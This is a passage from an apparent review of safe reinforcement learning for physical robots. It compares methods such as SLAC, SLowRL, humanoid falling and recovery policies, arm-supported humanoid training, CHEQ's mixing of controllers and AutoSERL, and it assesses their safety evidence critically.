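Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three other approaches. SERL learned from scratch on the physical robot, and RLPD continued training there using data from a simulation of the task. The third used a policy from simulation without further training. The table gives successes in ten attempts after training and, in brackets, safety violations during training on the physical robot.

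| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a mark off a whiteboard | 9 (1) | 0 (8) | 4 (34) | 2 |
| Wipe the board from behind an obstacle | 8 (4) | 0 (22) | 2 (37) | 2 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9 (0) | 0 (6) | 3 (26) | 4 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 (0) | 0 (9) | 0 (33) | 0 |

Over the four tasks, SLAC had five violations in 200 minutes, about one every 40 minutes. RLPD had 130, or one every minute and a half. Training in simulation first did not by itself make the physical robot safer, since RLPD had more violations than SERL in every task, although RLPD had simulated experience of the task and SERL had none. Hu and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps RLPD's robot had learned to approach the board or table and so made contact more often, while SERL's robot seldom got that far.

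It is unclear how much of SLAC's safety comes from the penalties, because the team did not test a version without them. Longer commands and fewer decisions may have prevented many of the violations on their own. The team did test versions without the separate control of features, with a different learning algorithm, and with shorter commands, and all learned more slowly.

A restricted set of actions also limits what the robot can learn. If the decoder never produced a certain wrist movement in the simulator, the policy cannot learn it on the hardware. Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting the decoder during real training for more delicate tasks, but this could weaken the precautions it learned in simulation.

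### Small corrections to a walking policy

A legged robot running a policy trained in simulation can usually walk, if not very well. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) assume that such a policy is mostly right and needs only a small correction. They tested this with trotting and forward jumping on the Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped.

Each layer of the policy network multiplies its input $x$ by a large table of weights, $W_0$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of these weights. SLowRL freezes them and adds a second term,

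$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $B$ is a single column of numbers and $A$ is a single row. (This is a rank-1 version of low-rank adaptation, a technique developed for language models.) A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights in $W_0$, but only 512 numbers in $A$ and $B$. Across the team's networks, the number of adjustable weights fell by about 99%. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the robot behaves exactly as it did in the simulator.

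Two further safeguards protect the robot: a limit on how far its body may tilt and, as in SafeExplorer, a recovery policy that takes over when the robot exceeds that limit. The recovery policy was also trained in simulation, from many starting positions, and the same policy is used for both movements.

The table shows the average number of failures per training run, over four runs. Failures include falls, collisions and joints that exceed their limits.

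| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights adjustable, no safeguards | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights adjustable, with safeguards | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The safeguards prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three-quarters of those in jumping, and the small rank-1 correction removed most of the rest. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that a rank-1 correction is a kind of safety filter, because it cannot produce the violent, rapidly alternating commands that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does. Commands did become smoother with SLowRL, but the team did not test the correction without the safeguards, so its separate effect is uncertain.

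These counts need some caution because the paper does not specify whether the failures occurred in simulation or on the physical robot, and it reports hardware training only for the jump. Its text also gives 27 failures for the jump where the table gives 17.5, and claims that SLowRL had none. The starting policy was also deliberately fragile, which probably raised the number of failures without safeguards.

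The figures for training time saved come from simulation. The team trained the policy in one simulator, then adapted it in another that had different contact physics and ran at the speed of a real robot. SLowRL regained the original performance 38% sooner for trotting and 55% sooner for jumping. The paper's headline figure of 46.5% is the average of the two.

On the physical Go2, the average reward for jumping rose from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes. With all weights adjustable and the same safeguards, the reward levelled off near −15. This is good evidence that a small correction can work on hardware. It is weaker evidence about damage, because the team reports no separate count of falls for the physical robot and tested only on flat ground, with a motion-capture system tracking the body.

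### Learning to fall

A recovery policy sometimes fails, and a heavy robot then needs to fall without breaking. It can practise this in a simulator before it attempts anything risky on hardware. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do so, with a curriculum of stronger and stronger pushes:

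| Training setting | Start of training | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the push (newtons) | 50 to 350 | 100 to 600 | 150 to 850 |
| Initial speed in each horizontal direction (m/s) | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.225 | Up to 0.35 |

The pushes come from any direction and hit the head, torso or pelvis. The robot's starting posture also becomes more varied, and some hip motors fail. The difficulty rises steadily with training time, and the robot doesn't have to pass a test before moving to a harder level. This is reasonable in a simulator, where an 850-newton push does no physical damage to a robot that isn't ready for it.

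Choosing the reward was harder. In early experiments, the team rewarded the robot for bracing itself with its arms, as people do, but the reward did not account for the damage that bracing was supposed to prevent. The robot learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a physical robot.

The final reward instead penalises the causes of damage, including contact forces, excessive torque and joints hitting the ends of their range. Contact forces on the head, torso and pelvis incur an extra penalty. The robot still learned to use its arms, but it bent them into a triangle that distributed the impact over several joints. It also spread its legs to lower its centre of mass.

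Shi and colleagues tested the falling policy in 162 simulated situations, with pushes of up to 750 newtons and motor failures while walking. They compared it with switching the motors off, holding the default pose, and continuing to run an ordinary standing and walking policy. The falling policy had the lowest contact forces and the least energy in the robot's moving parts. Switching the motors off was worst on every measure. The ordinary policy produced higher contact forces than holding the default pose, so a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls may be damaged more than one that holds its pose.

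The triangle reduced contact forces on the head, torso and pelvis but increased them on the wrists, and it made the waist joint hit the end of its range harder than when the robot held its default pose. The team considers the waist strong enough to take this, but on another humanoid it might be the first part to break.

The team also pushed over a physical G1 while it was walking on the spot, and it braced itself in the same way. They did not measure the forces. They switched to the falling policy as they pushed the robot, so it did not have to detect the fall.

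### Getting up again

A robot that can stand up by itself needs less human help between attempts. In *HiFAR*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained this skill in two simulated stages for the Booster T1, a humanoid 118 cm tall.

In the first stage, the robot lies on its back or front and uses only the joints that move its body forwards, backwards, up and down. It can bend further and push harder than the real robot. This makes it easier to find a way of standing up, and the extra force causes no damage in a simulator. The second stage adds sideways hip movements, awkward positions such as crossed legs, and realistic limits on the joints and motors. The program sets the weights of the new parts of the network to zero so they do not disturb what the robot learned in the first stage.

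The physical robot stood up in all 40 trials, taking an average of 2.7 seconds in the 20 trials from its back and 2.9 seconds in the 20 from its front. By the formula for failure-free tests given earlier, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The robot also stood up on slopes, outdoors and with a 5 kg load. Chen and colleagues recorded success and speed, but not impacts or wear. A fast recovery may be harder on the motors than a slow one, although the reward penalises high torque and abrupt movements.

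A robot can also get up after a fall that should have counted as unsafe. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to fall and get up, first on flat ground and then on stairs, slopes and rough terrain. The policy uses a camera to find safe places for the hands and feet. A physical G1 running a version without the camera sometimes stood up after sideways falls and falls towards stairs, but only after its upper body had hit something unsafely. With the camera, more recoveries avoided such contact, although there were only five trials in each setting.

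In simulation, Azulay and colleagues measured the greatest contact force on any part of the robot. It was 2.0 kilonewtons for their policy, roughly the weight of 200 kg, and 2.4 kilonewtons for a version that processed the terrain and the target posture separately. Both versions got up about equally often, so counting only successful recoveries would have missed the difference of nearly 20% in peak force.

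None of these three teams then used the new skill as a fallback while training a riskier movement on hardware. A humanoid that can fall and get up would plausibly suffer less damage while learning to run, but the teams did not measure this.

### When the estimate of danger is wrong

A safety critic from a simulator has learned the simulator's physics, including its mistakes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the program blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10%:

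| Action | Risk estimated in simulation | Actual risk on hardware | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 4% | 4% | Allows it |
| Long step | 9% | 25% | Allows it |
| Fast turn | 20% | 8% | Blocks it |

The robot will soon fall during long steps, and the critic can learn from this if it continues to train, though each correction requires a fall. Training may never correct the mistake about fast turns, because the robot is not allowed to try them and so collects no evidence that they are safe. Over time, the critic may therefore correct the risk estimates that were too low but keep those that were too high, leaving the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

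SQRL's experiments included a mild version of this problem. In one test, the quadruped's feet had 25% more grip during fine-tuning than during pre-training, and the method still worked. But more grip probably makes a slip less likely. Reducing the grip would have been a harder test, and simulating more grip than the real floor has is the more dangerous error on hardware.

Daneshmand and colleagues report that learning the boundaries of the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because the boundaries did not match the physical robot, which is why the tilt limits in SLowRL are set by hand. They also found that the critic, which estimates future reward, transfers badly. When they moved a policy to the second simulator and froze its critic, the policy failed to learn a good gait, and the critic's error remained almost 30 times as high as when both could adapt. A safety critic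 learns in much the same way, so it may well have the same problem.

A fixed tilt limit is cruder than a learned estimate, but people can check it on the robot before training starts. It is probably better for a simple hazard such as tipping over. For a robot arm among glasses and bottles, where nobody could list every dangerous movement, a learned estimate may be the only practical option despite its errors.

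### Randomised simulation

Researchers usually compensate for an inaccurate simulator by varying its settings at random during training, which is known as domain randomisation. They hope that the physical robot's properties will lie within the simulated range. Chen and colleagues varied the friction and softness of the ground, the robot's mass and the stiffness of its joints, among other things.

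A policy trained in simulation can work even outside the range of conditions it was trained on. The mass of the T1's torso varied by up to 20% during training, but in a different simulator the robot still stood up in every trial with 80% more torso mass. With the torso's mass doubled, it could still stand up from its front but always failed from its back. Lower friction also made it fail. It stood up from its front in nine out of ten trials at a friction coefficient of 0.2 and in none at 0.1. A designer can find such limits safely in a simulator, then keep the physical robot away from them.

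Randomisation cannot prepare a robot for effects that the designer did not vary or the simulator cannot represent. In the SLAC experiments, the policy trained only in simulation, with randomised observations, succeeded in just 8 of 40 attempts on the physical robot. Varying what the robot sees does not teach it how a sponge drags across a whiteboard. When Azulay and colleagues doubled the height and steepness of their simulated terrain, their robot also recovered less often, especially on rubble, which it had not trained on.

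Wider randomisation can also reduce performance. If a policy has to work on both ice and rubber but cannot detect which surface is underfoot, the robot will tend to take short, slow steps on both. Daneshmand and colleagues describe such policies as overly conservative because they do not use everything the robot can do. A team may then have to continue training on hardware to recover the lost performance, which exposes the robot to exploration that was meant to happen in simulation.

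Caution helps a recovery policy, however, because the policy only has to bring the robot back to a stable stance. SLowRL therefore trains its recovery policy with wide variation in mass, friction and outside forces, and keeps it fixed on the hardware while the main policy adapts to the particular robot and floor.

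## Support that is withdrawn as the robot learns

A robot that must keep learning on hardware can get help while it moves. A harness can carry part of its weight, or a conventional controller can share control with the learned policy. This help can act at every step, whereas CISR's interventions act only when the learner is in danger. The curriculum withdraws the help in stages, and usually none remains in the target task.

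Help for a physical robot has to be built, but some forms of help exist only in a simulator, such as the extra strength in HiFAR's first stage. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), the limit on motor torque starts at ten times the physical robot's and later falls to the real value.

### A robot arm that holds up a humanoid

Laboratories typically hang a humanoid from a fixed frame while it trains. Hu and colleagues, who developed Robot Trains Robot, argue that the frame limits what the robot can practise and often drags at it before it has learned to balance. They instead used a robot arm to support ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, with four elastic ropes running from the end of the arm to the robot's shoulders. The ropes stretch, so they pull gradually when the robot stumbles instead of jerking it.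 A sensor at the end of the arm measures the forces on it.

For the walking task, the humanoid is on a treadmill, which keeps it within reach of the arm. Training works as follows:

- When the robot pulls forwards, backwards or sideways, the arm gives way and follows it. The arm does not give way vertically, so it helps the robot stay upright.
- The arm comes down by 2 cm at a steady rate over 50,000 steps, which reduces the support to nearly zero.
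- The treadmill adjusts its speed to the horizontal pull on the arm and the lean of the robot's torso. For safety, it never exceeds 0.24 metres per second.
- If the torso pitches too far or the horizontal force becomes large, the program ends the attempt. The arm then lifts the robot so that it can start again without human help.

The treadmill also supplies the reward. A robot on a treadmill hardly moves relative to the room, so the program uses the speed of the belt, $v$, as the robot's walking speed:

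$$r = \exp\bigl(-100\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2\bigr)$$

The reward is 1 at the target speed and about 0.37 when the belt is 0.1 metres per second too slow or too fast.

The policy had already learned to walk in simulation. Besides the sensor readings, it receives a list of 1,024 numbers that represents physical properties such as friction and mass. On the hardware, the program adjusted only this list. When Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned all the weights of an ordinary policy, its reward improved at first and then collapsed. In SLowRL, a small correction also worked better than an unrestricted one.

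### How the support affected learning

After 20 minutes of training on the hardware, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy from simulation. To find out what the arm contributed, Hu and colleagues trained the robot with other kinds of support, three times each. They tested all the policies with the treadmill at 0.15 metres per second and the arm in its low position, free to follow the robot. The table gives average results.

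| Support during real-world training | Sideways tilt of torso | Forward or backward tilt | Vertical force on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm follows the robot and comes down gradually | 5.3° | 3.0° | 1.0 N |
| Arm comes down gradually but does not follow | 9.7° | 8.9° | 2.3 N |
| Arm follows but stays high | 8.7° | 7.2° | 2.4 N |
| Arm follows but is low from the start | 11.4° | 6.4° | 3.2 N |
| No real-world training | 6.3° | 3.7° | 3.7 N |

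The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so after the full method it put about 3% of its weight on the arm, compared with 11% before real-world training.

An arm that did not follow the robot often dragged it back, much as a fixed frame would. Keeping the arm high throughout training withdrew help too late. The robot's reward rose very quickly because it was leaning on the ropes, then collapsed in the test when the arm was lower. With the arm low from the start, help ended too soon and the robot kept falling early in training. It gained little useful experience from these attempts and improved more slowly.

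All three alternatives left the robot tilting more than it had before any real-world training, although it leaned on the arm less. Badly chosen support can therefore undo part of what a policy learned in simulation. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each method had only three runs, and the sideways tilt after training with the low arm varied by more than half its average.

In the other task, swinging on the ropes, the robot started with an untrained network and learned a regular swing within 15 minutes. For part of the training, the arm moved back and forth by up to 5 cm in time with the swing to make it bigger, then stayed still. In another version, the arm moved against the swing to dampen it. Robots trained with either version did better than robots trained with an arm that never moved, and making the swing bigger worked best.

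Hu and colleagues think the help let the critic learn early what a good swing looks like, so the robot could later return to such states by itself. That does not explain why moving against the swing also worked. Perhaps the robot benefited from experiencing more varied swings.

### Falls that nobody counted

Hu and colleagues' results on walking speed, posture and forces show that this support helps a robot learn on hardware. An arm that catches a falling robot very probably prevents some breakages, but they report no count of falls or damage, so their results don't show how many.

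Hu and colleagues chose ToddlerBot partly because it is light and robust enough to train unattended. According to *ToddlerBot* (2025), the robot withstands up to seven falls before something breaks, and a repair takes 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 minutes of assembly. An untrained policy could fall seven times within minutes, so even this robot needs the arm. A full-sized humanoid would need a much stronger one. Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or a bridge crane with force sensors, but have not tried either.

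The researchers also set the schedule for this task by hand, and the arm comes down whether or not the robot is ready. Heat could make this a problem. In a test of ToddlerBot walking on the spot, its longest run without a fall was 19 minutes, and it fell more often as its motors warmed up. A 20-minute schedule would remove the last of the support at about the time the motors are hottest. Hu and colleagues consider the motors resistant enough to overheating for more than an hour of continuous use, but a warm motor may respond differently even if it has not overheated.

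The ropes also stayed attached during the tests, so the tests measured how little the robot used the arm, not whether it could walk without it.

### Sharing control with a conventional controller

A robot arm that polishes a surface does not need anything to hold it up. It can get help from a conventional controller, which engineers program by hand to follow a fixed path. Such a controller is usually safe but not very good at the task. CHEQ, a method that Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, introduced with a simulated racing car, mixes the controller's command with that of a learned policy:

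$$a = (1 - w)\,a_{\text{controller}} + w\,a_{\text{learned}}$$

Here $w$ is the learned share. At $w = 0$ the controller would act alone, and at $w = 1$ the learned policy does.

To set the share, CHEQ trains several critics and uses the standard deviation of their predictions, $u$, as a measure of uncertainty. The learned share is highest when $u$ is below a lower limit $u_{\min}$ and lowest when it is above an upper limit $u_{\max}$. Between the two, with the share ranging from 0.2 to 1, the formula is

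$$w = 0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{u_{\max} - u}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, applied CHEQ to an arm that moves a polishing tool over a small curved bridge. The command includes the tool's next position and the stiffness of the arm, which determines how hard the tool presses when the surface holds it away from its target. In their simulation, the limits on $u$ were 0.02 and 0.2, and the controller always requested a vertical stiffness of 50 newtons per metre. Suppose that the learned policy requests 120:

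| Uncertainty $u$ | Learned share | Stiffness sent to the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 120 = 64 |
| 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 120 = 92 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 120 |

The program recalculates the learned policy's share of control at every step, so the policy can have full control on a familiar stretch of the bridge and very little a moment later. As the critics train on more data, their predictions converge and the share tends to rise, which produces a curriculum without separate stages.

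Mixing commands can disrupt learning because the robot does not carry out exactly the command the policy chose. SafeExplorer has a similar problem during rescues. CHEQ records the policy's own command and gives the policy its current share of the mix as an input. The racing study shows why this input matters with a cart that balances a pole while a faulty controller keeps pushing it to the left. When the policy's share rose over time, only a policy that received the share as an input learned to compensate.

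### Polishing in simulation and on hardware

In the simulated polishing task, an episode ends in failure if the arm crosses a safety limit, for example by moving faster than 0.5 metres per second or pressing with more than 25 newtons. Across ten runs, CHEQ averaged 56 failures per run and learned to polish better than a conventional controller with carefully tuned stiffness.

Cramer and colleagues compared CHEQ with two versions of Soft Actor-Critic. One trained under the same limits and failed to learn the task. Its episodes kept ending early, and in the first 300,000 steps it explored less than half of the path. The other trained without limits and learned the task, but failed more than 6,000 times. Cramer and colleagues describe CHEQ's reduction in failures as three orders of magnitude, but their counts give a factor of about a hundred. The real difference may be larger, because they counted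 at most one failure per episode and the version without limits kept going after each failure.

On a physical arm, CHEQ learned to polish well in eight hours, with five failures. That is very few, but standard reinforcement learning was not run on the hardware for comparison. The simulation suggests it would have failed far more often, which is a good reason not to run it on a physical arm.

When the arm had learned to polish on the hardware, the learned policy's share of the command was still about 0.2, the minimum. A share this small makes large mistakes almost impossible. In the simulation, for example, the highest vertical stiffness the policy can output is 130, which at this share would raise the command only from 50 to 66. The hardware experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy can safely learn a small correction to a working controller, but weaker evidence about what happens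 as the controller is withdrawn. With longer training the share rose, and each increase temporarily lowered the reward, but the arm did not polish any better.

Withdrawing the support matters less for polishing than for walking. A polishing robot can keep its conventional controller permanently, as it could a safety filter, but a humanoid in a kitchen cannot bring along a robot arm to hold it up.

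### Withdrawing help by schedule or by confidence

Withdrawing support on a schedule has the same strengths and weaknesses as the fixed task schedules described earlier. The arm in Robot Trains Robot also cannot give more support during a difficult step. Support based on a measure of confidence can, at least in principle, adapt to both the robot's progress and the situation.

Varying the learned share allowed the racing car to become fast with fewer failures than ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. With a constant share of 0.5, the car left the track less often during training than with the basic version of CHEQ, which varies the share, but it drove much more slowly. A second version of CHEQ, which updated its networks 20 times per step, had fewer than 20 failures on average. Some of that reduction came from faster learning, since frequent updates also greatly reduced failures without a controller.

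Cramer and colleagues then tested the trained cars on ten new tracks. In unfamiliar bends, the controller took over much of the driving. The basic version completed 97% of its runs and the faster-learning version 95%, compared with 100% for the slower conventional controller alone. In the failed runs, the program had correctly detected that it was uncertain, but the controller could not keep the car on the track. As with the sliding cube described earlier, help may be useless if it arrives too late. A controller that is safe at its own speed may not be safe when it takes over a car going much faster.

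Confidence can also mislead, because the standard deviation shows only whether the critics agree, not whether they predict a good result. If they all predict with near certainty that the policy's next action will lead to a crash, the formula gives the policy full control. This may be rare, since the policy normally avoids actions that its critics rate badly. The critics can also agree on a wrong prediction, for instance if a worn polishing pad has changed the friction since they last trained.

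The two studies of CHEQ also show that the limits on uncertainty need to be set carefully. In racing, a lower upper limit led to slightly fewer failures but a slightly slower car. In polishing, the agent's share of control fluctuated so much early in training that on hardware it would have made the tool chatter against the surface. Cramer and colleagues therefore averaged the uncertainty over ten steps, which makes the movement smoother but delays the controller's return when something goes wrong.

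Another option is to withdraw help when the robot succeeds, as with the promotion tests described earlier. *WARL* (Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) does this with simulated quadrupeds learning to jump over hurdles and gaps. At first, a second policy can push the robot's body in any direction with a force of up to 1,000 newtons, more than five times the robot's weight. The program records the pushes that lead to success. The robot then has to repeat the movement with 20% less force, and the maximum force also falls by 20%. Each phase continues until the robot succeeds more than 60% of the time and its success rate has levelled off. After 21 reductions, the force is below 1% of its original maximum and the program removes it.

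The robot learned to clear a hurdle half a metre high almost every time within about 100 rounds of training with the assisting force, but needed about 2,000 rounds to learn to do without it. Its success rate fell when the force decreased, then recovered. When Yoneda and colleagues left out the phases in which the robot adapts to weaker pushes, only three of ten runs succeeded. A fixed schedule based on the speed of the initial learning would have removed the force far too early.

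The experiment also suggests that help can affect which solution the robot finds. In a task with two footholds in the middle of a wide gap, the robot ignored them and jumped the whole distance. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that the force made the jump so easy to find that the robot never tried the footholds. On a physical robot, the longer jump could well cause a harder landing, which a test that measures only success would not detect.

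Robot Trains Robot could probably use a similar test, because the arm already measures how much weight the robot puts on it. The program could lower the arm only after this force has stayed small for several minutes, and raise it again after repeated falls. Hu and colleagues did not try this. The program would still need to limit how long the robot may take to meet the test, since a robot that can lean on its ropes has little incentive to stop.

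### Help from a single demonstration

A robot arm that supports another robot is expensive, and many tasks have no conventional controller that works. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead help the robot with a method called AutoSERL, which uses one recorded demonstration of the task and some geometric rules. They tested it on physical arms that plugged in connectors, hung objects on a hook and opened a drawer.

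Before training, a person marks two recovery points on the demonstrated path. At the first, the arm is in a safe position near the object, and at the second it is in stable contact with it. During training, the program checks the arm at every step:

1. It finds the nearest point within a short section of the demonstrated path. This section moves forward along the path as the episode continues.
2. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from that point, the program takes over and brings it back to within 5 mm. It does not do this if the point lies behind the gripper, because that would undo progress.
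3. If the gripper has made less than 5 mm of progress along the path in 20 steps, and is between the two recovery points, the program treats it as stuck. It moves the arm to the first recovery point and replays the demonstration as far as the second.
4. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off all help for the rest of training.

The 2 cm limit also helps to prevent collisions, provided that the demonstration stays well clear of obstacles.

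After training, AutoSERL succeeded without help in all 50 test episodes of every task. The table compares it with SERL, which had 20 demonstrations but no interventions, and HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary.

| Task | Training time with AutoSERL | SERL's successes after the same time | Training time with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 minutes | 20 of 50 | 6 minutes |
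| Insert a plug | 8 minutes | 0 of 50 | 8 minutes |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 minutes | 0 of 50 | 48 minutes |
| Hang up correction tape | 25 minutes | 6 of 50 | 60 minutes |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 0 of 50 | 70 minutes |
| Open a drawer | 45 minutes | 0 of 50 | 45 minutes |

Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the formula for failure-free tests given earlier. The policies did more than copy the demonstration. In the plug task, the trained robot needed 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

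Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the recovery rule, the robot learned to insert plugs and USB connectors less well than with no interventions. The distance rule sometimes guided it into positions where it was almost stuck, and nothing then got it out.

Liu and colleagues tested when to withdraw help on the drawer task. When the help never ended, the robot's success rate peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. They attribute the fall to the robot's reliance on corrections and to unnecessary rescues when the program mistook small, careful movements for being stuck. Ending the help after a successful episode with fewer than 50 interventions also gave worse results than the stricter limit of ten, because the robot lost its guidance too soon.

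The rule for ending help is still a weak safety test. One successful episode ends the help permanently, even if the success was lucky or included nine interventions. The recovery rule also depends on a single path, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle tasks that go wrong in many different ways. For example, if the arm dropped a spoon, replaying part of its movement would not return the spoon to the gripper.

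Like Hu and colleagues, they report no count of collisions or damage. Interventions became less frequent during training, but an intervention may prevent a collision or merely save time. The rules also use only the arm's position, so a connector pressed hard against the edge of its socket can stay there for up to 20 steps before the program reacts. A fragile connector would need a separate limit on force, like the one in the polishing experiments.
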